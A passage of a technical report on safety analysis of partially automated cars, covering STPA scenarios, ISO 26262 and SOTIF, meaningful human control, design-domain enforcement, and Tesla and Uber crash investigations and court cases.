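In Step 4, analysts look for reasons control could fail. A controller may break, follow a flawed rule, receive a bad command from another controller, or have a process model that does not match the road. Or the command may be right but have no effect, perhaps because the brakes have failed or the road is icy. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list single causes such as "radar fault", which hides how several causes combine. A scenario should therefore describe a sequence of events.

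In the first scenario, no component fails. The car is following a van at 110 km/h when the van changes lane and reveals a stopped car 120 metres ahead. The radar detects it immediately. At this speed, lane and speed control discards stationary radar echoes unless it has previously tracked the object moving, because bridges and road signs produce similar echoes. Its process model therefore shows an empty lane, and it maintains speed (U1). The driver is looking ahead, so driver monitoring correctly gives no warning. The car has slowed by itself behind other traffic on hundreds of trips, so the driver waits for it to do so again. Emergency braking does not act until the camera confirms the obstacle, 46 metres from the stopped car (U3). Even with full braking from there, the car hits it at about 53 km/h.

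Every part met its specification. A driver who expected no help from the car would have had about two seconds to start braking and still stop. The danger comes from combining three rules that are each reasonable alone: ignoring echoes that usually come from signs, not braking hard on the evidence of one sensor, and leaving drivers alone while their eyes are on the road.

The driver's mistaken expectation could also have come from experience with another car. Monkhouse and colleagues found that Audi used the name Traffic Jam Assist on two models with different sensors, only one of which could follow the traffic around a stationary vehicle.

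In the second scenario, a component does fail. At dusk, the infrared lamp that lights the driver's face burns out, and the camera can no longer find the driver's eyes. The designers made the software keep its last valid reading when data are missing, so it continues to report an attentive driver. The driver reads a message for eight seconds and gets no alert (U6). Lane and speed control ignores a stopped car ahead, as before, and the driver does not brake (U8). Emergency braking again starts 46 metres from the car, too late to stop. An engineer reviewing parts one at a time might well rate the lamp as minor, since the car drives normally without it.

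### Requirements someone can test

Each scenario should end in requirements that a tester could find the car to have failed.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| R1: At 110 km/h, lane and speed control stops the car for a stationary vehicle visible from 150 m, without help from the driver | Drive towards a dummy car on a closed track, by day and at night |
| R2: When a vehicle moves aside and reveals a stationary one 80 m ahead at 110 km/h, full braking starts within half a second | Repeat with a lead vehicle that changes lane |
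| R3: The car never brakes harder than 2 m/s² for bridges, signs or vehicles parked beside the lane | Replay 10,000 recorded passes and drive a sample of them |
| R4: If driver monitoring cannot find the driver's eyes for two seconds, it alerts the driver; after five more, it orders a slowdown | Disconnect the lamp, then cover the camera |
| R5: Within 30 days, the manufacturer reviews every case of hard braking with the system on and records what it decided | Audit a sample of the records |

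Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 117 metres to stop from 110 km/h, so R1 leaves it about one second to detect the vehicle and decide. Under full braking, it needs about 60 metres, plus the 15 it covers in the half-second that R2 allows.

R2 and R3 conflict, because software that brakes on less evidence will brake unnecessarily more often. The designers might add a sensor or lower the system's top speed to 80 km/h, which would cut the full braking distance from 60 metres to about 32. Both changes are much easier to make before the car is built.

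### What the other methods and standards are still for

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "the brakes do not respond", and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components, and engineers work out how each one could fail and what would follow. Both methods suit machinery whose parts break independently and at known rates.

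Leveson and Thomas argue that these assumptions no longer hold once software and people share control. In one of their examples, a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. In their account, the interaction between the pilots and the software caused the accident without any part breaking.

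The first column of an STPA table prompts an engineer to consider "software ignores stopped car." A careful engineer could also write that into a fault tree, but nothing in the fault tree method prompts the idea.

Unlike these methods, the two ISO standards set out a whole development process. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from the limits of a system that is working as designed. Its first version, in 2019, was meant for lower levels of automation. The later standard covers Levels 1 to 5, according to *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022). Engineers following it use past experience and field data to search for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle.

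| Method or standard | What it picks up in the example | Where engineers still need it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that leave the car without brakes | Calculating how likely a car with backup brakes is to lose both sets |
| FMEA | The burnt-out lamp | Checking every sensor, power supply and actuator |
| ISO 26262 | The lamp, and the software's failure to notice it | Setting how rigorous the design of electronics and software must be |
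| SOTIF | The rule that discards stationary echoes | Finding the limits of sensors and software, and deciding what remaining risk is acceptable |
| STPA | The way these causes combine with the driver's expectations and the manufacturer's settings | Supplying hazards and requirements to the other four |

A team can use the STPA technique within either standard. Monkhouse considers it a particularly good fit for SOTIF, which includes mismatches between what the system does and what a human expects among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour.

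### Why the controllability rating is doubtful

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event for how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could occur, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, which is called controllability. The three ratings together determine an integrity level, and a higher level requires more rigorous design work. If analysts assume that the driver can easily avoid the harm, the requirements for the system are therefore less demanding.

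Monkhouse traces the idea's use in the car industry to European research projects in the early 1990s and shows that it works well for ordinary cars. If a fault makes the engine deliver more power than the driver asked for, the driver will lift off the pedal or brake. Engineers can therefore set a limit, such as requiring that acceleration not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than a second. The ratings depend heavily on expert opinion, but a later project found that desk-based ratings correlated with the results of vehicle simulations.

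Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind the rating: the driver is always in control of the car, the driver is therefore always aware of what is happening, and a system that develops a fault can safely switch itself off.

Hands-free driving puts all three in doubt. If the steering assistance cuts out in a bend at 110 km/h, a driver holding the wheel feels the change and corrects it, but one with both hands in their lap has to notice the drift, reach for the wheel and judge how far to turn it. Research cited by Monkhouse and colleagues suggests that this response may be late, and also too strong or erratic. Here the system switching off is itself the dangerous event. Monkhouse similarly argues that a driver who needs lane-keeping assistance, which corrects a drifting car, has probably already lost track of the situation.

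The rating also becomes circular. The analyst gives the system credit by assuming that the driver will step in, but the analysis is supposed to determine whether the driver can. SOTIF has the same problem because it proposes using the ISO 26262 scheme to classify risk.

Monkhouse concludes that automation "potentially invalidates the risk model" and that engineers should re-evaluate it. In the meantime, a cautious analyst could rate each event twice, once for a driver who is watching the road and once for a driver who has looked away for as long as driver monitoring permits, and use the worse rating unless tests justify the better one. Manufacturers could object that this would raise costs. They could also point out that a Level 2 driver has a duty to watch the road, but that duty is poor evidence of what the driver will be able to do in the next two seconds.

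### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, FMEA and similar methods, STPA found all the causes that the other methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure at all. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause.

Hiding the accident from the analysts is good test design. But Leveson and Thomas give no counts, do not name the studies, and refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Leveson also created STPA. Without the numbers, readers cannot tell whether the extra causes were important, or whether the STPA teams had more time or skill.

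Other authors mostly compare the methods by reasoning. Monkhouse argues that STPA takes a broader view because it includes human operators, the surroundings and the interactions between parts. This is convincing, since analysts are more likely to find what their method makes them look for, but it leaves the size of the advantage unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to give equally experienced teams the same system and number of hours, then compare their findings with what later went wrong on the road.

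### Software that learns to drive

In the example, an analyst can find the rule that discards stationary echoes because someone wrote it. End-to-end driving systems may have no such rule to find, because developers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving commands as one. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to these systems in two ways. It extends the control structure back through five stages (information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment), and it treats the parts inside the learned model, such as perception and planning, as separate elements of the diagram.

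Kou and colleagues tried this on a Level 3 motorway system and list 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of which occur before deployment. In one, the developers leave vehicles weaving across each other at motorway ramps out of the training scenes. In another, they train the system in a way that leaves it poor at detecting small debris on the road. In one of the three that occur in deployment, the system doesn't issue a takeover request when the car leaves its operational design domain. Kou and colleagues trace this to four possible causes: monitoring that reacts too slowly to a sudden change, delayed messages, badly set thresholds, and a prompt that is too easy to miss at speed.

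For the stopped car, this approach would mean searching the software's training data, rather than its rules, for the control gap. If the data contained few stationary vehicles in live lanes, a requirement could set a minimum number, with separate minimums for night and rain.

Kou and colleagues say that traditional STPA would have missed most of their 14 entries, but they did not run the two methods side by side. They also describe traditional STPA as focused on operation, whereas Leveson and Thomas's handbook recommends starting at the concept stage and shows a control structure that covers both development and operation. An analyst who drew the training team as a controller could reach many of the same findings with ordinary STPA. UniSTPA is still a useful checklist for analysts who would not think to do that. Its second extension needs a model with distinct modules, so it offers less for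 a single network without them.

### Cost, and language models as assistants

Authors disagree about how expensive STPA is. Leveson and Thomas say it took much less time and money than traditional methods. Kou and colleagues rate its cost as high and that of fault trees as low. Neither group reports how many hours the analyses took. The small example above has 48 combinations before anyone writes a scenario, and Monkhouse and colleagues cite a US government analysis of a lane-centring system whose diagram has 26 elements. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with broad groups, such as "the flight crew", and adding detail only later, which should reduce the work.

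Several research groups are trying to reduce the work STPA requires by using large language models. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer free software that automates parts of the process. They tested it on STPA models built by engineers and researchers and report "a high degree of accuracy".

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of such tools. They say the typical faults are citing safety standards that do not exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and keeping no record of how a result was reached. Their own tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot with such an action or explain why none applies. Automatic checks then look for problems such as vague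 wording and unverified standards. If any errors remain, the tool blocks the PDF and email versions of the report unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a reason.

The model also received 21 written principles, such as not fabricating evidence and making constraints measurable. On a set of adversarial test prompts (n = 20), these principles raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not produce a similar increase. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

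These results show more about how well the tool behaves than about whether its analysis is right. The safety score measures how the model behaves under pressure. A list of 183 entries is no better than one of 45 if the extra entries are repeats, and an engineer has to read them all. Comparing the lists is also hard. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models only because they had named the same controllers differently. For now, a sensible division of labour is for the model to fill in the combinations and for people who know the car to define the control structure, since an error in that structure affects every later step.

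### No probabilities and no proof of completeness

STPA does not give the probability of a crash. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, and that early estimates lead teams to dismiss real hazards as too unlikely to matter. They mention an aircraft battery whose maker expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

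The battery case shows that an estimate can be badly wrong. That is a reason to distrust early figures, but teams still need figures. A manufacturer that can afford only two of the five requirements above needs to know how often cars break down in live lanes and how often lamps burn out, and it can measure both. STPA lets a team rank its findings only by the seriousness of the losses they lead to, and in the example nearly all of them lead to death or injury. SOTIF also allows a team to define acceptable risk as a rate of incidents per hour, and STPA cannot show that a system meets such a rate. STPA's results are better used to decide what to measure.

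It is harder to judge whether an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is plausible in a narrow sense, because a command that leads to a hazard must be absent, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. The claim does not cover the contexts in which a command might be unsafe or the causes of unsafe commands, and several of the handbook's lists of causes end in "etc." An analyst who has never seen a van pull aside to reveal a stopped car may not think to include that situation.

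Other methods have the same weakness. A fault tree, for example, contains only the events that someone thought to include. An STPA table at least shows which combinations the team considered, so a reviewer can check the work more easily by looking for empty cells, but the analysis can still be incomplete.

### Signs of a poor analysis

An assessor can often spot a weak STPA without knowing much about the car. The quickest check is to read the entries for the driver. If the driver appears only as the person who takes over when something goes wrong, the analysts have assumed a driver who makes no mistakes. The analysis should list unsafe control actions for the driver, each with scenarios that explain what the driver could see, what they expected and why. Monkhouse's version of STPA has the team list in advance everything the driver must be able to do to keep the car safe, and adds two types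 of loss scenario for shared control.

Every controller on the diagram needs the information its decisions depend on. For each downward arrow, an assessor can ask how the controller would detect that the command was needed and, afterwards, that it had worked. In the hands-free car, this check would show that driver monitoring receives no information about the road ahead.

Many diagrams include only the car and its driver. They leave out the people who chose the braking limit and the time a driver may look away, and any requirement like R5 that would make those people review the results. An analysis without an organisational level tends to end in advice to the driver, because the driver is the only human it includes.

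The requirements come last. Kou and colleagues derive one that calls for "high-sensitivity" monitoring of the edge of the operational design domain, but no test can show that a system fails it until someone specifies how sensitive the monitoring must be. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" ("to be determined") where they do not yet have a figure. An assessor can search a document for "TBD" and ask who will supply each number and by when.

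## Testing whether the responsible human can exercise control

The controllability rating in ISO 26262 assumes that a driver can step in. An assessor can test that assumption by asking whether the car is under meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which scientists, entrepreneurs and others called in 2015 for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions, tracking and tracing. A group of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology has worked out what these conditions mean for cars.

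### Tracking and tracing

A car meets the tracking condition to the extent that its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. These reasons include intentions, plans and values, and they can conflict. In an example from Calvert and colleagues, a driver in a hurry wants to ignore a stop sign. The car should stop anyway, so other people's reasons, such as lawmakers', must outweigh the driver's. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues arrange reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake is proximal (close), and a legislator's aim of reducing deaths is distal (remote).

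The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they may have to answer for what it does. Understanding includes both knowing how the system works and having the skill to use it.

The hands-free car in the previous section does badly on both. Its speed control ignores radar echoes from stationary objects, which serves the designers' aim of preventing needless braking but not the driver's aim of avoiding a stopped car. The driver expects to be blamed for any crash but has never heard of this rule, and the engineers who understand it may not expect to answer for its results.

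Santoni de Sio and colleagues contrast their idea of control with the one in road traffic conventions and ISO 26262, where control means one operator can steer the machine directly. On the Delft view, an engineer can have some control without ever driving the car, and a driver can lack control even while steering. Both conditions for control can be met to varying degrees.

### Turning the conditions into an assessment

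The assessor first lists everyone in the chain, from the driver to the regulator, and what each is responsible for. A control structure diagram already contains most of the names. The assessor then checks whether each person has the knowledge, ability, time and motivation to do the job.

Receiving a manual does not ensure that a driver has the necessary knowledge. In their 2023 chapter, Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as drivers with specific training to give the road their full attention when they needed to.

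A driver's ability to exercise control depends on what the automation leaves the driver to do. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, counted what a newly licensed European driver has to master. Driving by hand takes 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 kinds of "knowledge-based" behaviour, meaning reasoning through an unfamiliar situation. At Level 2 the totals are 114, 250 and 81. The driver therefore has slightly less routine work but more situations to work out on the spot, which is harder. The totals are rough because the researchers relied on inference where the literature had gaps, and the count gives checking the oil the same weight as an emergency stop.

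To check time, the assessor compares the seconds that a situation allows with the seconds that people need, which a later section covers.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody is, or feels, responsible for ensuring that drivers understand the assistance features in their cars. The examiners doubted that training could solve the problem and wanted designs that do not make monitoring a key task.

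The 2023 chapter adds the vehicle and the road to the list of people, because humans build their reasons into both. A speed law or the choice of operational design domain is a distal form of control, while a traffic light or a hand on the wheel is a proximal one. This distinction helps an assessor see who could close a gap. In late 2021 NHTSA began investigating a feature that let people play video games on the central screen of a moving Tesla. Tesla said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped the driver from playing. Within about a week of the investigation opening, Tesla locked the games whenever the car was moving. Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet pages while moving, reported the problem to NHTSA and recalled the cars. The designers could remove the temptation with a software change instead of relying on bored drivers to resist it.

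### Scoring the answers

The Delft group also offers a scoring method called the evaluation cascade. Assessors give each person a score, up to 5, on four aspects: exercising operational control, being involved at all, understanding the system, and understanding their own moral responsibility for it. For each aspect they keep the highest score that anyone achieved. The result is the lowest of those four:

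final score = min(best A, best B, best C, best D)

The group's example was a car that either a human or the software can drive. Its four scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2 out of 5. Operational control was easy to find, but nobody had a good understanding of the system and their own responsibility for it.

The cascade formula can give full marks even when no single person has both the understanding and the responsibility that tracing requires. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The formula keeps the two fives. It would be better to take each person's lower score and then use the highest of these, which gives 1. The scores are also subjective, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the total.

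In 2020, Calvert and Mecacci tried a more mathematical version, writing equations for a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. They described many of the links in their framework only in words, such as the effect of society's values on acceptable risk, because nobody knows how to express them as equations. The approach may help designers tune a system, but it does little to show whether a particular driver can step in.

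### The police-car collision of May 2018

In May 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a police car parked at the side of a street in California. The Tesla's driver had minor injuries. Calvert and colleagues had only press reports of this crash. They list the driver's state and actions as unknown and suggest, without confirmation, that the car may have followed unclear road markings.

The table sorts their findings into the four checks. The designers' ability and time are inferred from the fact that Tesla can update its cars' software.

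| | Driver | Tesla's designers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Watch the road and act immediately | Decide what the system does and where it works |
| Knowledge | The manual gave a general warning; what this driver understood is unknown | Knew the system's limits, having published them |
| Ability | Doubtful, going by research on other drivers | Could change the software and its alerts |
| Time | Unknown without the speed and the line of sight | Months or years before the crash |
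| Motivation | Should have expected to answer for a crash | Weak, going by the disclaimers |

Calvert and colleagues conclude that the car met neither condition. It failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the obvious reason not to hit a parked vehicle, whatever caused the failure. Nearly every crash would fail this test, since nobody wants cars to hit things. The test is more informative if the assessor also asks whose reasons the car did respond to. If it was following a painted line, it was responding to the wish to stay in lane but not to the far more important wish to avoid a collision.

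The tracing result is weaker for the driver than for the designers because it relies on studies showing that people monitor automation badly, and there is no evidence that this driver did. The driver may have seen the police car and expected the Tesla to steer around it, which would be a lack of knowledge, or may have been looking at a phone, which would be inattention. These problems have different remedies. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the car's log, its alerts, the sight lines and an interview with the driver.

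### What Tesla drivers report

The Delft group also applied the two conditions to everyday driving in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025). The study used interviews with 103 people who drove with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an early version of a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. The interviewers recruited them mainly through Tesla groups on social media and spoke to them by video for 78 minutes on average. The analysis left out four interviews in German.

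To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for mentions of four safety features and judged whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver had felt safe. Both were true in more than 80 percent of the passages about blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Drivers described crashes that these features had prevented, but also debris that the car failed to detect and "phantom braking" for obstacles that weren't there.

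To assess tracing, the researchers looked at what drivers said about keeping their hands on the wheel, staying alert, being ready to act and accepting responsibility.

| Topic | What drivers mentioned (number of drivers) |
|---|---|
| Hands | Both on the wheel (39); one on the wheel (13); depends on Autopilot or FSD Beta (16) |
| Alertness | Watching the surroundings (17); different on motorways (7); depends on Autopilot or FSD Beta (26) |
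| Readiness to act | Hands placed to steer (19); feet placed for the pedals (10); depends on Autopilot or FSD Beta (28) |
| Responsibility | Agree that it is theirs (19) |

The drivers knew the rules, and those who discussed responsibility accepted it. One said that blaming Autopilot in court would be a losing argument. Their behaviour depended on how much they trusted the system. They generally saw FSD Beta as riskier than Autopilot and reported being more alert when using it, and one described being "hyper aware". Another no longer paid full attention on familiar roads, and a third jiggled the wheel to make the prompts go away. Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully meets the conditions for meaningful human control.

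This is evidence against relying on warnings and signed agreements, because drivers who accepted responsibility still let their attention slip. It also suggests that a more reliable system can leave its driver less able to take over. Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they may well have been more careful than average.

The study can't show how common these habits are. Nineteen drivers accepted responsibility, but the other 80 did not necessarily refuse it, because the counts only show who brought up the subject. People also tend to describe their own driving favourably, and the researchers had no data from the cars to check these accounts against. The "knowledge" questions were also too narrow, because they asked about hands and alertness. Tracing requires drivers to know when the car will fail to detect a stopped lorry, and a driver can know both rules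 without knowing that.

In an earlier analysis of the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) compared tracking with how safe people felt. From passages about accelerating, braking, changing lane and keeping lane, they judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and whether the driver felt safe.

In total, drivers felt unsafe in 37 passages, and in all 37 the car had not done what they wanted. They felt safe in another 54, but in 13 of these the car had not done what they wanted either. Some of those drivers felt safe because they were ready to take over, such as one who kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others gave the car the benefit of the doubt, including one who was unsure about the lane it had picked but then decided its choice was better.

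A driver's unease is therefore worth investigating, but confidence is poor evidence of control. The method partly produces the first result, because the researchers took both judgments from the same few sentences. A driver who says "it braked too hard and I felt unsafe" has given them the basis for both.

### Responsibility gaps and the moral crumple zone

If nobody in the chain passes the checks, it may be unclear who should answer for a crash. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, since their makers may be unable to predict what they will do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later separated four kinds, which Calvert and colleagues summarise:

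- A **culpability gap** means that nobody can fairly take the blame.
- A **moral accountability gap** means that the people involved cannot make sense of what happened or explain it to each other.
- A **public accountability gap** means that citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decisions.
- An **active responsibility gap** means that the people who design, use or control the system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

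Before a crash, an assessor can look for only the last of these, which largely overlaps with the four checks.

The opposite mistake is to blame the nearest person. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, says that person is in a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame for something they had little power to control, which protects the technology and its makers.

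### Two court cases

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In 2019, a county attorney had found no basis for charging Uber.

The operator only partly fits Elish's description. She knew the rule against using a phone, chose to break it, and would probably have had time to act if she had been watching. A court could fairly hold her responsible for that, so there was no culpability gap in her case. But she had no power over the disabled brakes or the decision to leave her alone in the car. The managers who had that power showed an active responsibility gap, which the criminal case did not address. Arizona left a public accountability gap by not asking for a safety plan, because it could not have explained to its residents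 why it considered the tests safe.

*Benavides v. Tesla* was a civil case, so the jury could divide the fault. The fullest account of the figures at hand is *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relays the American outlet Electrek. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

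In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The appeal was still under way in November 2026, and its arguments correspond closely to the checks. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that the driver had a misleading picture of Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Their argument is partly about what the driver knew. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

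Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* that a manufacturers' association objects that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. Whether carmakers have that duty is a question about distal control. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million.

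The verdict is closer than the Tempe prosecution to how a control assessment assigns responsibility, because the jury found two parties at fault that could have prevented the death. The difference is partly procedural, since a criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty and cannot assign a third of the guilt to a company. The 33 percent figure is the jury's judgment of Tesla's fault, not a measure of how much control Tesla had. Neither case shows that courts generally favour drivers or manufacturers.

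### Objections

The Delft group partly accepts the criticism that meaningful human control is too abstract to measure. Calvert and colleagues write in the 2023 chapter that the abstractness of the principles has slowed their use, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept that some of the ideas will always be partly qualitative. The theory also leaves open whose reasons should count, so two assessors could disagree about the same car. The group replies that society has to make that choice, which the group's scales and tables at least make visible. That seems enough for a checklist but not for a pass mark. An assessor can reduce the problem by stating whose reasons count, and what those reasons are, before looking at the results.

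A manufacturer might also use the theory to justify a weak design. It could train the driver, have them accept an on-screen warning, and claim that the car's behaviour now traces back to someone who understands it. The 2025 interview study shows how easily this can happen. Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's own guidelines do, and didn't examine whether anyone at Tesla met the tracing condition.

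Under the theory, accepting a duty counts for nothing without the ability to carry it out. But this principle has force only if a system can fail the assessment. Calvert and colleagues cite researchers who would keep systems that need an immediate response from the driver off the road. If assessors cannot recommend that, they will tend to approve whatever division of labour the manufacturer has chosen.

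The most serious objection is that human control may make driving less safe. People get tired and distracted, and automation can do better without them. Calvert and colleagues report that 64 fully automated metro lines were running in 42 cities in 2018, with no known major accident caused mainly by the automation, although data on minor incidents are scarce. A defender of the theory could reply that meaningful human control does not require driving the vehicle, and that people still control these trains distally because they separated the tracks from other traffic, fitted platform doors and staff the control rooms.

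This answers the objection for metros, but ordinary roads have no platform doors, and designers cannot plan for everything that might enter a lane. Researchers do not yet know whether better control in the Delft sense reduces crashes. Santoni de Sio and colleagues list the link between clearer responsibility and road safety as a subject for future research.

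## Keeping the system within the conditions it was designed for

Carmakers can restrict where and when their software drives. The first fail-safe is to enforce the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for. The system can't be switched on outside those conditions, and if they stop holding during a trip, it slows down or returns control to the driver.

A carmaker can instead describe the domain in the owner's manual and rely on drivers to stay within it. Tesla did this with Autopilot, and the NTSB criticised the practice after three fatal crashes.

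### Turning a written limit into an enforced one

"Use on motorways in good weather" means nothing to software, which can only compare a measurement with a threshold. An engineer has to turn the phrase into something the car can check, in five steps:

1. Write each limit as a measurable condition. "Good weather" might become "the car can detect a stationary vehicle far enough ahead to stop".
2. Choose the sensor or map that will detect it.
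3. Set a margin for measurement errors and for the time the car needs to respond.
4. Define the response: refuse to switch on, slow down, or hand over.
5. Test the boundary from both sides.

For the hands-free motorway car of the earlier hazard analysis, the first four steps might produce this table. The figures are again illustrative.

| Limit in words | Measurable condition | Source | Margin | Response |
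|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways only | Separate carriageways and no crossings at road level | Digital map and satellite positioning | The domain ends 1 km before the motorway does | Refuse to switch on; near the end, ask the driver to take over |
| Clear lane markings | Both lines visible for 60 m ahead | Camera | Three seconds of continuous detection before switching on | Refuse to switch on; if the lines disappear, slow down and hand over |
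| Enough visibility | Room to stop for a stationary vehicle | Camera and radar | 10 m | Lower the speed; below 50 m of visibility, hand over |

The safest response is for the system not to switch on outside its design domain, because a human is already driving. Leaving the domain during a trip is harder to handle, since someone has to take over a moving car. The end of a motorway is on the map, so the car can give half a minute's notice, but it may give none before fog or a stretch of worn lane markings.

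Margins also stop the system from switching on and off repeatedly. In patchy fog, visibility might cross the 50-metre threshold every few seconds. The designers could require 70 metres for a full minute before the driver can switch the system on again.

Engineers testing the boundary of the domain should count both the times the system drives outside it and the times it refuses to drive inside it. Useful test cases include a service road beside the motorway, where a positioning error of a few metres can make the system mistake one road for the other, and a junction that opened after the last map update.

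### A speed limit for fog

A car is within its visibility limit if it can stop in the distance it can see. Let *d* be the distance at which the car reliably detects a stationary vehicle, *m* the margin, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect, *a* the deceleration and *v* the speed. The car covers *vt* during the delay and *v*²/2*a* while braking, so the highest safe speed satisfies:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = *d* − *m*

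Solving for the speed gives:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*d* − *m*))

Suppose fog cuts the detection distance to 80 metres and the margin is 10 metres, leaving 70 metres in which to stop. The software takes one second to respond, then brakes at 4 m/s², the limit for lane and speed control in this car. The maximum safe speed is then 20 m/s (72 km/h), because the car travels 20 metres during the delay and 50 metres while braking.

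At Level 2 the driver is the backup, so the speed should also leave the driver room to stop. An attentive driver might need two seconds to respond and then brake at 5 m/s² on a damp road. That lowers the limit to 65 km/h.

| Detection distance | Highest speed if the software brakes | Highest speed if the driver has to |
|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 111 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 120 m | 93 km/h | 88 km/h |
| 80 m | 72 km/h | 65 km/h |
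| 50 m | 51 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 30 m | 33 km/h | 26 km/h |

The car should keep to the lower figure in each row. Even that figure is valid only if the driver is watching the road and can see as far as the camera.

These are also the speeds at which the car should enter the fog. Slowing from 110 to 65 km/h takes about 76 metres at 4 m/s², plus 31 metres in the first second, before braking begins. The car must therefore detect a fog bank from more than 100 metres away to reach its edge at 65 km/h. Otherwise it will spend several seconds unable to stop within the distance it can see.

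Slowing down in fog can also be dangerous, because human drivers behind may still be travelling at 90 km/h. This is one reason for the system to hand over to the driver when visibility is below 50 metres, instead of continuing along a motorway at 26 km/h. But the driver must then cope with the same fog, so it would be better to start the handover while visibility is still falling.

### Three crashes with Autopilot

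Three crashes between 2016 and 2019 that killed Tesla drivers who had Autopilot switched on led the NTSB to examine how Tesla limited the system's use.

| | Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | US-27A, a divided highway with crossings at road level | US-101, a motorway | US-441, a divided highway with crossings and driveways |
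| Speed | 74 mph (119 km/h); limit 65 mph | 71 mph (114 km/h); limit 65 mph | 69 mph (111 km/h); limit 55 mph |
| What Autopilot did not handle | A lorry turning across the car's path | A place where two lanes diverged | A lorry crossing the car's path |
| Driver | Inattentive; did not brake or steer | Probably playing a game on a phone; did not brake or steer | Inattentive; did not brake or steer |

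The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), report HAR-17/02, examines the Williston crash, which happened on a clear afternoon on a straight road. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic, and the Mercedes that NHTSA tested for comparison did not respond effectively to it either.

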